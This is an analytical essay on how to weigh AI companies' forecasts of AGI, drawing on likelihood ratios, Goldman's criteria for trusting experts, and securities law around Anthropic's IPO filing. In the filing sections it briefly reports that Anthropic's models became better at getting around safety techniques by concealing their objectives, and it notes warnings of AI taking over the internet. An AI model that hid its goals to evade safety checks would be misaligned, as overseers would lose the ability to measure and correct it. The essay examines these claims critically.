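Measured progress did not slow during this period. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The cost argument also weakened, because OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass one difficult reasoning test in late 2024 but got the same result for $11 a year later. Epoch AI also pointed out that Ord's efficiency estimate was based on little data from o1 and o3.

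Opinion then reversed within weeks. Claude Code spread among programmers and non-programmers over the winter holidays, and Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February 2026. Both companies said the new models had helped to build themselves. 80,000 Hours had recorded an episode in late January on why timelines had grown, and in February it added an update on why they had since shrunk. It suspected that both shifts had gone too far. It also suggested that models might have improved steadily until they were good enough to be worth using at work, which would feel like a sudden acceleration.

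Forecasts that changed later in 2026 had better grounds. Dwarkesh Patel brought his date for superintelligence forward after AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, and METR found evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster. The weight a new date deserves depends partly on what the forecaster has learned since giving the last one. When several forecasts move in the same week because everyone is excited about the same product, each adds almost no evidence to the others.

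### What insiders know and what they gain

People inside the companies have used unreleased models and know about failed training runs, which companies seldom announce. But this knowledge mostly concerns the next model or two. It helps with a forecast for next spring, but much less with one for 2030, which depends on research that nobody has done yet.

Insiders also have reasons to favour early dates. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, which would be reckless if it expected useful AI to stop improving for twenty years. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other to go public and win over investors. An early date also helps recruitment, because gifted researchers would rather join the last stage of a historic project than the middle of a long one.

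A company's forecast can mislead people even if everyone in the company is sincere. Suppose that 100 equally well-informed researchers give probabilities of AGI within three years that range evenly from 0% to 100%, and that only those above 50% take jobs at AI companies. The average among all of them is 50%, but the average inside the companies is 75%. The difference comes entirely from who chose to work there, so surveying more employees selected in the same way would make the 75% figure look more reliable without correcting it.

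Optimism inside the companies could also come from what people see there. The views of former employees help a little in distinguishing this from financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. He still thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not. Financial interest can't explain that view, but selection might, since he was presumably already inclined towards such views when he joined OpenAI.

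### Goldman's criteria

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice can't simply check the experts' reasoning, because much of it relies on facts that only experts can judge. Goldman proposed five other sources of evidence:

1. how well each expert argues and answers the other side
2. how many other experts agree
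3. what people qualified to judge expertise think of them
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Some arguments about AI are easier for a novice to judge than Goldman's examples. Anyone can see that Jensen Huang declared AGI without defining it, or that Patel quoted his critic and conceded part of the criticism. Patel could still be wrong, but a person who answers objections has at least exposed their view to criticism.

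Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they reached their views somewhat independently. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds nothing, because they would agree whether or not he was right. Employees of one AI company are in a partly similar position, since they see the same internal results and passed through the same selection. Agreement from an opponent is much stronger evidence. 80,000 Hours cites policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Marcus and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, now expect AI that can replicate a human worker in about ten years, when they used to think it was decades away. Their shift is more persuasive than another early date from Altman because they had reputations as sceptics to protect.

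Credentials are of limited use for the third source, since Hassabis and LeCun both have excellent ones. An outside review of a specific estimate, such as METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private figures, is more useful.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice who can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still check whether the eclipse happens. Forecasts of AGI are harder to check, because AGI will arrive at most once and people will dispute whether it has. Novices therefore have to judge forecasters on their forecasts of smaller steps, such as the share of code that AI writes. This rightly favours people who make dated forecasts of such steps over people who only talk about AGI itself.

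### How far to discount an announcement

Given these considerations, a likelihood ratio can measure how much a company's forecast should change someone's estimate. Suppose a company would announce "AGI within three years" with probability 0.9 if the forecast was true and 0.6 if it was false. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Someone who began at 10% would end at only 14%. The 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, but 0.6 is easy to defend for a company that needs investors and has hired people who expect AGI soon.

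The same company's other possible statements are worth more:

| What the company does | Probability if AGI is within three years | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces AGI within three years | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Makes no such announcement | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Says AGI is more than ten years away | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 9% |

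The last row covers one way of making no announcement, so its probabilities are included in those of the row above. Readers learn little when a company that usually promises AGI does so again, since it would probably have done so anyway, but they learn a lot when it stops. Readers who follow only the bold announcements are therefore paying attention to the least informative ones.

If three companies made the same announcement independently, the ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and a probability of 50% would rise to 77%. But the three compete for the same investors and staff, so once one has promised AGI within three years, the others can hardly say it will take fifteen. The combined ratio should therefore be much closer to 1.5.

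The 0.6 should also differ between speakers. Musk has predicted AI smarter than any human within two years when it wasn't coming, so his figure should be close to 0.9, which makes his next prediction almost worthless as evidence. The figure should be lower for OpenAI's statements about its own research tools, because the company named a month in advance and had something to show that month.

### Warnings of danger

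One general test we can draw from the table is whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. Such a statement carries more weight because the speaker would seldom make it if it were false. AI companies often warn that their products could be catastrophic, and it may seem that no company would say this about itself without good reason.

But a company that warns that AI may soon become dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it may soon become powerful. Critics have accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to position itself against its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to get rules that would slow down rivals. Anthropic rejects that description, according to Fortune. Such a warning goes against the company's interest in one way but also benefits it, so it should count for little more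 than an ordinary forecast as evidence that AGI is close.

A company's admission that its product doesn't work well deserves more weight, because admitting a flaw, such as a model inventing legal cases, doesn't help sell the product. OpenAI also made a real concession when it said that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as its internal usage figures might suggest, since this makes those figures less impressive.

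Actions that cost money, such as Anthropic's delay in training its next model, are even better evidence of what a company believes. Fortune reports evidence in the other direction: in February, Anthropic dropped a central safety pledge that would have required something like a pause. Neither action shows that the company's belief is correct, since people have often spent fortunes on mistakes.

### What changes in a securities filing

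In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) presents this warning alongside one from Anthropic's prospectus, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The passage in the prospectus gives no date and doesn't mention a takeover of the internet. Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

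Legal liability is part of the reason. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue the company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in its registration statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. Investors can also sue over an interview, but they generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was, and that they themselves relied on it.

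The law applies to the registration statement as it reads when it takes effect, so a draft is a weaker commitment than the final version. Anthropic warned on the cover of its October filing that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

Companies get less legal protection for forecasts made in an initial public offering than for later ones. Since 1995, a "safe harbour" has shielded many forward-looking statements by companies whose shares already trade, provided the statements come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic can't rely on the safe harbour in its own offering.

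That doesn't make every failed forecast in an S-1 illegal. Courts may still find that specific warnings beside a forecast kept it from misleading anyone. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis investors would assume it had. Courts usually don't hold companies liable for vague optimism. A court would probably treat "Welcome to the AGI era" as sales talk, whereas a company that misreported a measured result would face much greater legal risk.

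The law therefore makes an S-1 most reliable on facts about the present and past. It is less reliable on risks, because a company has little to lose by listing too many. Investors can sue over a danger the company left out, but hardly over a listed one that never happened. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

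### What Anthropic told investors about self-improving AI

In the October filing, Anthropic said that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. According to Nolan, it warned investors that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

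Anthropic went further in the amended version of 2 November. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report that translates the new passage, quotes the company as saying that it had been slow in the past to notice a large increase in the speed of its research, and might be slow again. It added that models might improve faster than it could develop and test safeguards for them.

Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports Anthropic's warning that future models may "imminently" meet the company's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and its expectations for the next models, and said it had not found that any current model met the definition.

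AI could meet this threshold by speeding up progress dramatically while people still chose the projects and checked the results. Several news reports overstated it as a warning that AI would soon build itself. In June, Anthropic had written that "we are not there yet" on full recursive self-improvement, and that it was not inevitable.

A careful lawyer might want "may imminently" in the filing even if the chance was only one in ten, so the wording alone is weak evidence that the company thought it likely. It is more interesting that the new passage appeared between two versions a week apart. Anthropic may have had new results, or the regulator may have asked for more detail. METR's assessment had also ended four days earlier, and METR thought the company's public wording on acceleration had been too vague.

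Anthropic's admission that it failed to notice a past acceleration deserves more weight, because it concerns something that has already happened and makes management look less in control. It also makes the models look impressive, which is a reason for some caution. The law encourages such admissions, because American appeals courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred.

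Anthropic also wrote that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changes to its policy to keep people in control. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, the company has told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to carry out the most ambitious version of its plan safely. That is the clearest statement against interest in the filing. IT之家 says sceptics will see the passage on self-improvement as promotion, which is fair for the word "imminently" but much less so for the admission about supervision.

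### Combining a projection with independent evidence

A projection and the independent evidence can be combined in five steps:

1. Restate the forecast so that somebody outside the company could find it false.
2. Estimate its probability from evidence that the company didn't produce.
3. Ask how likely the company's statements would be if the forecast was true, and if it was false, and adjust the estimate by the ratio.
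4. Leave out anything that the independent evidence already includes.
5. Write down what should have happened by an earlier date if the forecast is on course.

OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called it "a legitimate AI researcher", which is too vague to check. A better forecast would be that by the end of that month OpenAI will have a system that can take a research project of several months from choosing the question to reaching a sound result, with no more supervision than a capable human researcher needs. An outside evaluator would have to agree that the system can do this.

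METR's time horizons are a reasonable place to start. Astra's is about one working week. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 32 working weeks by March 2028. At one doubling every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would reach only about six weeks. The forecast depends on horizons doubling at close to the faster rate.

Time horizons may not be enough, because a researcher has to choose the goal as well as reach it. METR's findings on the models' research designs and contributions to model training were much less impressive than the time horizons. However, companies have internal models ahead of Astra. A starting probability of 40% seems defensible, but so do 25% and 55%.

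OpenAI's own statements come next. The ratios are again illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence only | none | 40% |
| OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards the goal | 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.4 | 48% |
| OpenAI met its goal for a research intern | 1 | 48% |
| OpenAI says research as a whole will speed up less than its usage figures | 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 | 42% |

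OpenAI's report of progress counts for little because the company would probably say it was making progress eighteen months before the deadline even if it were behind. The intern gets a ratio of 1 because METR's measurement of Astra already covers much the same ability, so including both would count much of the same evidence twice.

OpenAI's statements have moved the estimate by two percentage points. Someone who started at 20% would end at 21%, and someone who started at 60% would end at 62%. Most of the disagreement about this forecast should therefore be about METR's measurements and what they leave out. OpenAI could change that by publishing results that would have looked different if it were not on track, or by letting its embedded evaluators publish them.

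The probability that OpenAI will *announce* an automated researcher by March 2028 should be well above 42%, because the company will again choose the definition and judge the result, as it did with the intern.

This can be checked long before then. By June 2027, the best public model's time horizon would be almost six working weeks at the faster doubling rate and about two and a half at the slower one. Raising the 42% considerably would be justified if the horizon is near six weeks and Anthropic or OpenAI has shown its evaluators, for the first time, that research was done with no human direction. If horizons are still under three weeks and people still choose all the projects, the estimate should fall well below 40%, regardless of what OpenAI says by then.
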